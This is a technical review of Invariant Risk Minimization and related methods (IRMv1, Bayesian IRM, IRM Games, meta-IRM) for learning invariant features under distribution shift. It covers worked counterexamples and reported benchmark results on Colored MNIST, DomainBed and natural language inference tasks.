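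The logistic loss never reaches zero, but a low risk is enough to make the penalty small. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L is an upper bound on how fast the derivative changes as the dummy classifier moves. If the derivative in an environment is g, a downhill step of length |g|/L lowers that environment's risk by at least g²/(2L). The risk starts at no more than δ and cannot become negative, so g²/(2L) is at most δ.

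The penalty falls very quickly as the network grows more confident. If the network gives every training example an output of 5 in the direction of its label, the penalty is 0.0011 in each environment. With outputs of 10, the penalty is 0.0000002.

Lin and colleagues trained three-layer networks by ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images and measured a penalty without applying it (their plots label it as REx's). They also measured the percentage of test images whose predictions could change if the color, the unstable feature, changed. The penalty rose as the networks learned the color and later fell to nearly zero as they memorized the labels, but the percentage stayed between 60% and 70%. The penalty vanished sooner with wider networks and smaller training sets. Bae and colleagues also report a near-zero IRMv1 penalty without invariant predictions.

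So a small penalty says little unless one also knows the training risk.

### How a large λ resists memorization

Those networks did not have the penalty in their training objective. With a large λ, memorization is harder. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, compare the gradient steps of IRMv1 and ERM for a single example under logistic loss. If the label is positive, the output is f and the predicted probability is s, IRMv1's step is ERM's step multiplied by

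1 − 2λ·f·(1 − s)·(1 − f·s)

When this factor is negative, training lowers the output even though the label is positive. At λ = 100, that happens for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, or probabilities between 50.3% and 78%. If a network starts with outputs near zero, training therefore pushes them back toward zero as soon as the network becomes slightly confident. When λ is below 3.8, training never lowers the output for a positive label.

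Qiao and Low describe a threshold above which the step reverses, which generally keeps predictions from becoming extreme. The reversal also has an upper limit. Beyond an output of 1.28, the penalty pushes a correct prediction further up, because the penalty shrinks again as the loss approaches zero. The formula also treats one example as a whole environment, but IRMv1 squares an average over the environment, so its effect on each example depends on whether the outputs in that environment are too large or too small overall.

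Qiao and Low trained networks on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise for 20,000 steps, long enough to overfit. ERM memorized the noisy labels. IRMv1 and REx with strong penalties memorized much less, although complete memorization would also have minimized their objectives. This is compatible with what Lin and colleagues found, since an optimizer need not reach every minimum, and a large penalty can't prevent memorization that happened before it was applied.

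Memorization matters because it can make the color the cheaper feature to learn. Suppose the color matches the true label in a share γ of n examples, the stable features always match it, and a share η of the recorded labels is wrong. A network that uses the stable features has to memorize the n·η wrong labels. One that uses the color has to memorize

n·(1 − γ)·(1 − 2η)

more examples than that. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this is 10 extra examples without label noise and 5 with 25% noise. Qiao and Low prove for linear classifiers with many more inputs than examples that, if this extra cost is small enough relative to how much simpler the color is, the classifier based on color has the smaller weights, which gradient descent on ERM tends to favor. Resistance to memorization counters this tendency. On real datasets, though, they found no clear evidence that it made IRMv1 better than ERM.

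### Bayesian and sparse versions

Lin and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian IRM (BIRM), replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. For a given representation, the method estimates one distribution from the pooled data and another from each environment. The penalty measures how much better each environment's distribution predicts that environment's labels than the pooled distribution does. If the representation contains only stable features, this difference goes to zero as the data grows. With little data, the distribution stays wide, whereas a single classifier would fit chance patterns in the sample.

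Computing this takes two approximations. BIRM assumes that the classifier's weights follow independent Gaussians, and it estimates the penalty by drawing random classifiers from them. If the draws for the shared and environment-specific distributions were separate, the penalty would be noisy even with unlimited data, and the noise could hide a difference close to zero. BIRM therefore uses the same random numbers for both, so most of the noise cancels.

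However, the distribution covers only the classifier on top of the representation. If the representation has memorized the labels, the classifiers that fit it could be similar in every environment. In Yoshida and Slavakis's tests on Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, a standard image network far larger than the original one, BIRM reached 66.5% test accuracy, modestly above IRMv1's 64.7%.

Another remedy reduces the network's capacity to memorize. According to Yoshida and Slavakis, *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* by Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) does this by pruning connections from a large network, which makes IRMv1 effective on large models. Pruning addresses the cause that Lin and colleagues identified, but it can't help when the color is easy enough for a small network to learn.

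### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis see the main weakness in training environments that are too similar. They simulate more varied ones without generating any data, by borrowing REx's extrapolation, in which some environments get negative weights. This works for risks because they are plain averages over the data, but IRMv1's penalty squares the average derivative. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the derivative of each example first and average afterwards:

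J_e = E^e[g²]

where g is the derivative for one example. They then combine the J_e in two ways. The first, mm-IRMv1, takes the largest weighted sum in which the weights add up to 1 and none falls below a chosen minimum. With two environments and a minimum of −1, this is twice the larger J_e minus the smaller. The second, v-IRMv1, adds up the J_e and a multiple of their variance.

Changing the order of squaring and averaging has a drawback, because J_e includes the variance of g, the same term that biases a penalty estimated from a single batch. In Example 1, J_e is 400 and 1,600 at the causal predictor but zero at the zero predictor, so λ can't be very large. The variance term makes more sense on Colored MNIST, where the digit is equally reliable in both environments. A rule that uses only the digit therefore has the same J_e in each, unlike a rule that uses color.

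One test used a linear regression with five stable and five unstable inputs. The correct weights are 1 for the stable inputs and 0 for the unstable ones. A single number set both the spread of the stable inputs and the noise in the unstable ones. The training environments became more similar from one setting to the next. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights.

| Training environments | Method | Error on stable inputs | Error on unstable inputs |
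|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | IRMv1 | 0.487 | 0.205 |
| 0.2 and 2 | v-IRMv1 | 0.414 | 0.218 |
| 0.2 and 2 | mm-IRMv1 | 0.218 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | IRMv1 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| 0.2 and 1 | v-IRMv1 | 0.503 | 0.360 |
| 0.2 and 1 | mm-IRMv1 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | IRMv1 | 1.418 | 0.686 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | v-IRMv1 | 1.151 | 0.581 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | mm-IRMv1 | 1.006 | 0.564 |

The improvement is largest in the middle setting. In the first, the standard deviations are larger than the errors, so the differences mean little. In the last, none of the three methods works. They all do worse than setting all ten weights to zero, which would give an error of 1 on the stable inputs and 0 on the unstable ones.

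The image experiments used ResNet-18. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with pictures of clothing.

| Method | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | Colored FashionMNIST, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% | 73.5% |
| BIRM | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| BIRM with the v penalty | 69.0% | 75.9% |

Over the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST data, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero. The new methods had higher values of this penalty but better test accuracy, so a lower penalty did not mean a more invariant network. Yoshida and Slavakis interpret this as IRMv1 overfitting its own penalty.

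Calibration did not improve along with accuracy on this task. The expected calibration error in the test environment was 10.4% for IRMv1 and 10.5% for both new versions. On Colored FashionMNIST, mm-IRMv1 lowered the error from 17.8% to 13.8%, while v-IRMv1 left it unchanged. Since calibration in every environment is equivalent to invariance, v-IRMv1's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it finds more invariant predictors.

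## Solving the two-level problem without the gradient penalty

IRMv1 simplifies the exact IRM problem in two ways, and a method can claim to be more exact by removing either simplification. First, IRMv1 only penalizes a classifier that isn't optimal, while a method that minimizes exactly finds the best classifier in each environment. Second, IRMv1 compares its classifier only with rescaled copies of itself, while IRM's definition compares it with every function of the features.

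Exact minimization alone does not remove the failure in the two-bit environments. In the worked case with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25, the spurious predictor 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 has zero penalty. If Φ outputs this predictor as its only feature, the best least-squares multiplier is 1 in both environments, so the linear constraint holds exactly. Allowing a linear classifier to use more features does not rule out this predictor, because Φ can still supply it as the only feature.

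The failure depends on Φ being able to mix the inputs. If Φ could only keep or drop each input, only X1 and the empty set would satisfy invariance. The regression on X1 has a coefficient of 0.8 in both environments, while the coefficient for X2 alone is 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. The regression on both inputs also differs between environments.

### Four inputs by hand

The two-bit problem is small enough to solve exactly in both senses. Each representation sorts the four possible inputs into groups, and it is invariant if each group's mean label is the same in both environments. The four inputs form 15 non-empty groups. The table shows nine of them, and reversing the signs of both bits gives the other six, whose means also change sign.

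| Group of inputs (X1, X2) | Mean label, β = 0.2 | Mean label, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| (1, −1) | 0.385 | 0.500 |
| Both with X1 = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both with X2 = 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Both with X1 = X2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both with X1 = −X2 | 0 | 0 |
| All except (1, 1) | −0.556 | −0.500 |
| All except (1, −1) | −0.057 | −0.088 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

Five groups pass: the two defined by the value of X1, the two defined by whether the inputs match, and the group of all four. Of the 15 ways to divide the four inputs into groups, three use only groups that pass. Dividing by X1 gives the predictor 0.8·X1, and the other two give zero. The total training risk is 0.36 for 0.8·X1 and 1 for the zero predictor, so IRM selects 0.8·X1. The spurious predictor has a different output for each of the four inputs, so it would need a representation that puts each input in its own group,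 and no single-input group passes.

This method needs the exact distributions, and it soon becomes impractical, since twenty inputs already have about 52 trillion groupings.

### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each environment its own classifier and averages the classifiers' outputs to make a prediction. This method appeared as IRM-Game in the Colored MNIST comparisons. Each environment is a player that can change only its own classifier, and it does so to lower the risk of the averaged prediction on its own data. The classifiers are in a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower that risk by changing its classifier while the others stay fixed.

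Their main theorem is that, for a given Φ, the averages at equilibrium are exactly the classifiers that are optimal in every environment. It requires a class of classifiers that contains all sums and multiples of its members. The proof has two short parts:

- Suppose the average w is optimal in every environment. Any change by one player produces another function in the class, which cannot have a lower risk than w in that player's environment. No player can gain, so this is an equilibrium.
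- Suppose w is not optimal in environment e, where some w′ does better. With E environments, the player for e can switch to E·w′ minus the sum of the other classifiers. The average then becomes w′, so the player gains, and this was not an equilibrium.

At an equilibrium, the minimization is therefore exact within whatever class of classifiers the players use. Linear functions and kernel methods, a family of nonlinear models, meet the theorem's requirement. Neural networks of fixed size don't, because the sum of two networks is generally a larger network. Ahuja and colleagues instead rely on the fact that networks of arbitrary depth can approximate the required functions.

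Ahuja and colleagues' game predates the two-bit counterexample, but their theorem determines the game's outcome on it. If Φ outputs the spurious predictor and the players use linear classifiers, both players choosing a multiplier of 1 is an equilibrium, so the failure remains. Allowing the players any cubic polynomial of the feature removes the failure. A cubic can take any chosen values at four points, so each player can correct all four outputs separately. These corrections differ between the environments, so no equilibrium exists on that representation.

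### When the game has no equilibrium

Ahuja and colleagues also argue that one can skip learning Φ, pass the input through unchanged and still recover every invariant predictor. Their theorem covers only one-to-one representations, which discard no information. With unrestricted classifiers, such a representation is invariant only if the mean label given the whole input is the same in every environment. This is the covariate-shift case, where ERM and IRM have the same solution. In Colored MNIST, the mean label given digit and color varies across environments, so the theorem's premise fails.

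The two-bit case, with linear classifiers and both inputs passed through unchanged, shows what happens then. The best weights on (X1, X2) are (0.665, 0.281) at β = 0.2 and (0.714, 0.214) at β = 0.25. If the players take turns and each makes its best move, the average of their classifiers switches between these two pairs forever. In every round, the second player's classifier moves by (0.098, −0.133) and the first player's moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the individual classifiers grow without limit.

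Limiting the weights ensures that an equilibrium exists for linear classifiers with a convex loss. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor is invariant if all the weights lie strictly inside the limits, but this guarantee does not hold if a weight is at its limit. For example, suppose the players use only X2, with weights between −5 and 5. The equilibrium weights are 5 at β = 0.2 and −4 at β = 0.25, so the averaged predictor is 0.5·X2. This predictor depends entirely on the unstable feature and is optimal only at β = 0.25.

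An ERM solution can also be an equilibrium, because no player can improve on a network that has memorized the training labels and has zero risk.

### Oscillation and early stopping

In practice, the players take turns making gradient steps. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that no known method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such games. In one version they tried, Φ passes the input through unchanged, so each classifier is a complete network, and both training and prediction require one network per environment. The other version trains a shared Φ to lower the total risk while the classifiers are held fixed. These updates are computed without considering how the equilibrium would change with Φ, so they push Φ toward using color whenever that lowers the training risk.

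Training accuracy rose at first and then oscillated. On Colored FashionMNIST, it moved between about 88%, when the average depended heavily on color, and 75%, when its correlation with color was near zero. The player for the environment where color was more reliable pushed the average towards color, and the other player pushed it back.

Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low state. After a minimum number of steps, they wait until training accuracy falls below a threshold, which they choose by looking at the accuracy plot. The stopping rule therefore relies on the better predictor having the lower training accuracy. This is true of Colored MNIST by design, but a user with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know whether it holds or where to set the threshold.

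The table gives test accuracy over ten runs. Of the last two tasks, one uses simple colored shapes and the other uses clothing with small patches of noise in place of color.

| Task | IRMv1 | Game, Φ fixed | Game, Φ trained | ERM without the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6% | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 49.1 ± 3.4% | 71.4% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 55.3 ± 12.4% | 69.3 ± 5.8% | 70.2 ± 1.5% | 74.7% |
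| Colored shapes | 51.8 ± 6.0% | 48.6 ± 3.1% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 67.0% |
| Clothing with noise patches | 63.9 ± 11.0% | 62.0 ± 2.0% | 61.5 ± 0.5% | 74.7% |

The game clearly did better than IRMv1 only on Colored FashionMNIST. Ahuja and colleagues emphasize its lower variance, but IRMv1's standard deviation on Colored MNIST was 9.6 points in their experiment and 2.5 in the original one. On the colored shapes, a steady 50% is no better than guessing. On the noise patches, all three methods scored at least ten points higher in testing than in training, which suggests they used the patches in reverse.

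### Making the classifiers agree

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the separate classifiers but requires them to be equal. This consensus constraint makes the inner problem much easier, because minimizing the sum of the risks then means fitting one classifier to the pooled data. But the best classifier for the pooled data need not be the best in each environment, so the outer problem still needs a gradient penalty, which is taken at the fitted classifier instead of at 1.0.

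With linear classifiers, this method also accepts the spurious two-bit predictor, because the best multiplier for the pooled data is 1 and the gradient at 1 is zero in both environments. Consensus alone therefore provides neither kind of exactness, although fitting the classifier removes IRMv1's fixed dummy classifier.

Yoshida and Slavakis tested the consensus method against IRMv1 with ResNet-18, using validation data from the test environment to choose settings for the two colored tasks. The consensus method scored higher than IRMv1 on Colored MNIST (67.2% against 64.7%) but lower on Colored FashionMNIST (67.3% against 74.3%) and on their two datasets of natural and drawn images. Its expected calibration error was higher than IRMv1's on Colored MNIST (13.7% against 10.4%) and lower on Colored FashionMNIST (10.4% against 17.8%). Yoshida and Slavakis were comparing the consensus method with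 a method of their own, so an independent test would be useful.

### Constraints with multipliers

Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace each inner minimization with the condition that the gradient with respect to w is zero:

minimize Σ R^e(w∘Φ), subject to ∇_w R^e(w∘Φ) = 0 for every training environment e

They present this reformulation as equivalent to exact IRM. It is equivalent for linear classifiers under square or logistic loss, but a nonlinear classifier can also have a zero gradient at a saddle point. The reformulation therefore allows exact minimization with linear classifiers, and the spurious two-bit predictor satisfies it.

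To solve it, they use the alternating direction method of multipliers. Each environment has its own copy w_e of the shared classifier w, along with two running totals, u_e and v_e. With Φ held fixed, the method repeats four steps:

- Adjust each w_e to lower R^e(w_e∘Φ) + (ρ0/2)·‖w_e − w + u_e‖² + (ρ1/2)·‖∇R^e(w_e∘Φ) + v_e‖².
- Set w to the average of w_e + u_e over the environments.
- Add w_e − w to u_e.
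- Add ∇R^e(w_e∘Φ) to v_e.

The numbers ρ0 and ρ1 set the strength of the two quadratic terms. The totals distinguish this method from an ordinary penalty. If a violation persists, its total grows and penalizes it more heavily, so the constraint can hold exactly without a very large λ. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* used a related method for the same reason. The updates for different environments can also run in parallel, and only the averaging step needs all of them.

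But if the representation still contains color, usually no w satisfies the constraint in every environment, so the totals cannot converge. Φ would have to change so that such a w exists. The algorithm from Alesiani and colleagues, however, updates Φ only to lower the total risk, as in the game. They also note that no general convergence result covers this problem.

The method was tested on a version of Example 1 in which X1, the cause of Y, and X2, a noisy effect of Y, have four components each. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights. Environment inference divides the training data into environments itself before applying IRM.

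| Method | Error on causal inputs | Error on noncausal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.000 | 0.756 |
| IRM | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| Multiplier method | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| Environment inference with IRM | 0.180 | 0.188 |

The multiplier method reduced IRM's errors by about a third, but an error of 0.183 still means a typical causal weight was off by 0.43 from its correct value of 1. Environment inference did equally well, so better environments helped about as much as a stricter solver.

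Alesiani and colleagues mainly study training on environments that arrive one after another, which makes the environments harder to compare. On a sequential Colored MNIST, they report test accuracy above 45% for their methods and much lower accuracy for ERM, IRMv1 and IRM Games. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing, even though they chose settings by performance in the test environment. With both environments available at once, the only one of their methods they report results for is a Bayesian variant of IRMv1 without the multipliers, which scored 66.6%, compared with 67.5% for IRMv1. They didn't run the multiplier method on the two-bit problem.

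### Measuring how far the classifiers spread

Another approach is to fit a classifier in each environment and penalize differences between their weights. Teney and colleagues proposed such a penalty in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020), which Kamath and colleagues list among the new ways of training in the IRM framework. If each classifier is fitted completely, the minimization is exact. With linear classifiers and a free Φ, however, this approach has the same weakness in the two-bit case, because the fitted multiplier on the spurious predictor is 1 in both environments.

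A penalty on weights also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 makes the fitted weights ten times smaller and their squared differences 100 times smaller, without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues fixed w to prevent the reverse problem, in which smaller features lowered the penalty. Shrinking only an unwanted feature increases the difference between its weights. If the features are X1 and c·X2, the two environments' best weights on the second differ by 0.066 at c = 1 and by 6.6 at c = 0.01. The difference disappears only at c = 0, as did the distance penalty that the IRM paper rejected.

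A penalty on fully fitted classifiers also requires knowing how they respond when Φ changes. Implicit differentiation can supply this. Let θ be a parameter of Φ and w_e the best classifier in environment e. The gradient of the risk with respect to w is zero at w_e, and differentiating this condition gives

dw_e/dθ = −(∂²R^e/∂w²)⁻¹ · ∂²R^e/∂w∂θ

This approach requires solving one linear system per environment, with as many equations as the classifier has weights. This is manageable for the last layer of a network, but the system's matrix has no inverse if a feature is always zero or duplicates another.

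The resulting signal can be weak, as Example 1 shows. For the feature X1 + cX2 at c = 0.1, the best multipliers for the two noise levels are almost equal. Increasing c lowers the smaller multiplier at a rate of 0.310 and the larger at a rate of 0.303, so reducing c brings them closer together, as it should. But for small c, their difference is about 0.05·c², and its square is about 0.0025·c⁴. IRMv1's penalty also rises with the fourth power of the weight on X2, so differentiating through the exact solution doesn't produce a clearer signal here.

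### Learning from one environment and testing on another

Bae and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a model so that a few further steps of training will have a desired effect. Their method, meta-IRM, takes a gradient step on one environment and then measures the risk of the updated model on the others. If θ now stands for all the network's parameters and η is the step size, the updated parameters and the objective are

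θ_i = θ − η·∇R^i(θ)

minimize Σ R^j(θ_i) over all pairs of different environments i and j

Bae and colleagues also add a penalty on the standard deviation of these risks. The gradient of the objective passes through the inner step, so it requires second derivatives through the whole network, whereas IRMv1 needs a second derivative only of the loss at the output. They give no timings. When they dropped the second derivatives, test accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 70.4% to 59.1%.

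Meta-IRM allows a nonlinear classifier, but it solves the inner minimization only approximately, by taking one or a few steps. It depends on stopping early, because if the inner problem had a single minimum and training reached it, every starting point θ would lead to the same θ_i, and the outer objective would have the same value for every θ.

The inner step also updates the whole predictor, whereas IRM keeps Φ fixed and refits only w. Bae and colleagues compared each layer's features before and after the inner step and found that those of the first two layers hardly changed, while those of the last layer changed more. The step therefore resembles refitting a classifier, but the objective still doesn't impose IRM's constraint.

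For a small step size and two environments, the objective without the extra penalty is approximately

R¹ + R² − 2η·(∇R¹ · ∇R²)

The last term favors parameters at which a step that helps one environment also helps the other. This does not necessarily discourage the use of color, because learning color initially helps in both training environments. Bae and colleagues did not test meta-IRM on the two-bit problem, but the linear case is easy to calculate. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and 0.25, one inner step of size 0.5 and no extra penalty, the two-level structure alone barely changes the result. The objective's minimum is at 0.696·X1 + 0.246·X2, and ERM's solution is 0.692·X1 + 0.246·X2.

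The experiments also suggest that the extra penalty matters. Without it, meta-IRM scored 64.2% on Colored MNIST, below IRMv1's 66.9%. The penalty resembles REx's, which also discourages unequal risks but applies to the model before any inner step. Using the same environment for the inner step and the outer risk reduced test accuracy to 13.6%, so the method needs to compare environments.

The full method did better than IRMv1 on most of the tasks that Bae and colleagues tried. The table gives accuracy in the reversed test environment.

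| Task | IRMv1 | Meta-IRM | ERM without the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 66.9% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Half as many training images | 58.5% | 68.3% | Not given |
| Five classes | 62.0% | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes | 58.6% | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| Sentences with added punctuation | 62.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| The same sentences without label noise | 67.4% | 73.0% | 76.7% |

The gains with little data and with many classes are large, although the IRMv1 results for five and ten classes were taken from Choe and colleagues rather than rerun. With five and ten classes, Meta-IRM outscores the grayscale model by no more than one standard deviation. Training stops when the validation risks in the training environments are similar enough. This rule requires another threshold but no test data.

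Another experiment shows that a higher test score does not necessarily mean a closer approximation to exact IRM. Bae and colleagues added a second misleading cue to Colored MNIST, a small patch whose position depends on the label. In one training environment, color is wrong 10% of the time and the patch 20%, and in the other these rates are swapped. In the reversed environment, where each cue is wrong 90% of the time, IRMv1 scored 13.4% and meta-IRM 54.5%. Bae and colleagues consider this a failure of IRMv1 that meta-IRM avoids.

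But exact IRM would fail here too. Suppose the two cues make their errors independently. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 36 to 1 in both environments. If we group together all the images where they disagree, the cues give no information about the label in either environment. A representation that keeps the digit and the number of cues pointing to label 1 is therefore invariant. ERM's best predictor needs only this information, because the two cues are equally reliable in the pooled data. No predictor has a lower training risk, so exact IRM must select this one.

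That predictor follows the cues when they agree and the digit when they don't. If it identified every digit correctly, its accuracy would be 94.5% when each cue is wrong 10% of the time, 88% at 20% and 14.5% at 90%. IRMv1 scored 93.5%, 86.4% and 13.4%, close to the exact solution on this task. Meta-IRM scored 58.1%, 56.8% and 54.5%. It avoided the collapse at 90% by departing from exact IRM, but stayed far below the 75% achievable from the digit alone. Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition, two environments are too few for two unstable features, and a better solver for the same objective cannot make up for that shortage.

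## Results on other benchmarks and on real data

On Colored MNIST, the experimenters chose color as the unstable feature and set how often it matched the wrong label in each environment. Nobody has this control over real data, such as photographs from different cameras or notes from different hospitals. A year after proposing IRM, two of its four inventors tested it on a range of image datasets and found no overall gain over ERM.

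Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a testbed that trains competing methods under the same conditions. It has seven image datasets, each divided into environments:

- Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, whose environments are digits turned by different angles
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, whose environments are styles of picture, such as photographs and drawings
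- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues

One study compared nine methods, holding out one environment at a time for testing and training on the others. It tried 20 random settings of each method for each held-out environment. Running the whole comparison three times required training 45,900 networks.

Someone then has to choose which of the 20 networks to report. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules:

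- Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out trains each setting several times, leaving out a different training environment each time. It picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the environments left out, and retrains on all of them.
- Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. They don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, since a real user has no such images.

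| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRMv1, Colored MNIST | ERM, average of the other six | IRMv1, average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 ± 0.1% | 51.8 ± 0.1% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 ± 1.2% | 36.3 ± 0.4% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5 ± 0.3% | 70.2 ± 0.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

Averaged over all seven datasets, IRMv1 scored 66.0% and ERM 67.0% with training-domain validation. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRMv1 scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. With the oracle, IRMv1 averaged 0.3 points above ERM, but only because of Colored MNIST, since it averaged 1.8 points below ERM on the other six datasets.

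None of the other methods improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. For the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) increased the number of methods to fourteen and got the same result.

### Why the selection rule changes the ranking

When color is reliable in training, training-domain validation favors networks that use it, so it tends to pick an IRMv1 network on which the penalty had little effect. When the environment with β = 0.9 is hidden, following the color gives 10% accuracy. When one of the others is hidden, color is right about half the time in training, so even ERM should follow the digit and score up to 75%. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53%, which is roughly what both methods scored.

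Leave-one-domain-out works badly here because only two environments remain for training, so each trial network is trained on just one. The IRMv1 penalty can't detect an unstable feature from a single environment. If the two environments are β = 0.2 and β = 0.9, a network that learns color in one scores 10% or 20% in the other, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. Leave-one-domain-out then favors settings that prevent learning. If this happened whenever β = 0.9 was among the training environments, the average test accuracy would be about 37%, close to what both methods scored.

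IRMv1 outperforms ERM only with oracle selection. ERM had the same access to test images and still scored 11.7 points lower, so the penalty produces networks that a search over ERM settings doesn't. These networks are hard to find without test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a selection rule, and "Invariant Risk Minimization" did not provide one.

Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, points out that even under DomainBed's protocol, information about the test data may leak through the choice of which hyperparameters to search. Yu recommends evaluating on several test environments.

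### Two readings of the tie

These results could mean that IRMv1 fails on realistic images, or that the datasets don't contain the kind of shift it was made for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves provide the main evidence for the second reading. They write that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to an image. For example, a drawing of a dog is still labeled as a dog. This is close to covariate shift, where ERM should in theory do as well as IRM. They also doubt that a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognize cartoons, and suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more useful test.

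IRMv1's weak results on Terra Incognita are harder to attribute to the wrong kind of shift, because backgrounds do mislead classifiers there and camera traps are one of the problems that motivated IRM. ERM's accuracy of 47.2 ± 0.4% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but IRMv1 scored only 47.9 ± 0.7% with training-domain validation and scored lower than ERM under the other two model-selection rules. A tie is unsurprising in theory, because photographs from different locations barely overlap, so IRM's constraint excludes very little.

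IRM doesn't always outperform ERM, even when the relation between color and label shifts. On a colored-digit task in GOOD, a benchmark for graph data, that relation shifts, and IRM scored 42.73 and ERM 42.90.

### Natural language inference

Text datasets contain shortcuts that nobody added deliberately. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Hypotheses with negation words often contradict the premise, so a model can do well without understanding the premise. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRMv1 on this task in three increasingly realistic settings.

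The simplest benchmark used strings of letters. An added letter matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. At test time, the added letter always indicated the wrong label. ERM scored 0% and IRMv1 scored 100%.

Dranker and colleagues next took real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and put an artificial marker at the start of each hypothesis. The marker indicated the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on these data. When the marker was always wrong, IRMv1 beat ERM by 4.3 points but closed less than half of the gap between ERM and a model trained without markers, which scored 88.9%. Dranker and colleagues point out that the sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy and the marker alone only about 80%, so ERM should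 not depend on the marker much.

The last setting used natural shortcuts, but the researchers still had to make them vary between environments. They trained a separate model on the hypothesis alone, sorted the examples by whether its confident predictions were right, and sampled two environments, one where 70% of these predictions were right and one where 90% were. They did the same on another dataset, MNLI, with a model that saw only features such as word overlap between the two sentences.

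| Shortcut | Test examples | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted marker | Misleading | 79.2 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.7 |
| Wording of the hypothesis | Misleading | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Wording of the hypothesis | Helpful | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 91.4 ± 2.9 |
| Word overlap | Misleading | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |
| Word overlap | Helpful | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 95.4 ± 1.1 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, except for word overlap, where they are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. With natural shortcuts, the gains on misleading examples are 2.5 and 1.5 points, small compared with the variation between runs. This may be partly because the misleading examples are inherently hard, since SNLI's human annotators agreed on them less often. On two outside test sets designed to expose shortcuts, IRMv1 did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues suspect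 that those sets contain shortcuts that the study's environments did not expose.

### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report much larger gains on real text. They ask whether it matters how a shortcut arises, and compare three mechanisms:

- **Label-generated.** The label determines the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST. The researchers insert a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. It matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never at test.
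- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports this variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always at test.
- **Selection.** The researchers insert nothing. They choose which texts to keep, so that an existing property lines up with the label in 70% and 90% of training cases and in no test case. For book reviews this property is the star rating, and for the other two datasets it is the length of the text.

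The three tasks are to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article belongs to, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance. Each dataset has about 87,000 to 128,000 texts. A frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, converts each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRMv1 train only a linear layer on top of it, for 25,000 steps, with λ = 100 for IRMv1. The table gives test accuracy after the shortcut reverses, over three runs.

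| Mechanism | Task | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 11.7 ± 0.3% | 67.2 ± 0.7% |
| Label-generated | News | 41.7 ± 1.1% | 79.8 ± 0.7% |
| Label-generated | Films | 14.7 ± 0.9% | 72.8 ± 0.8% |
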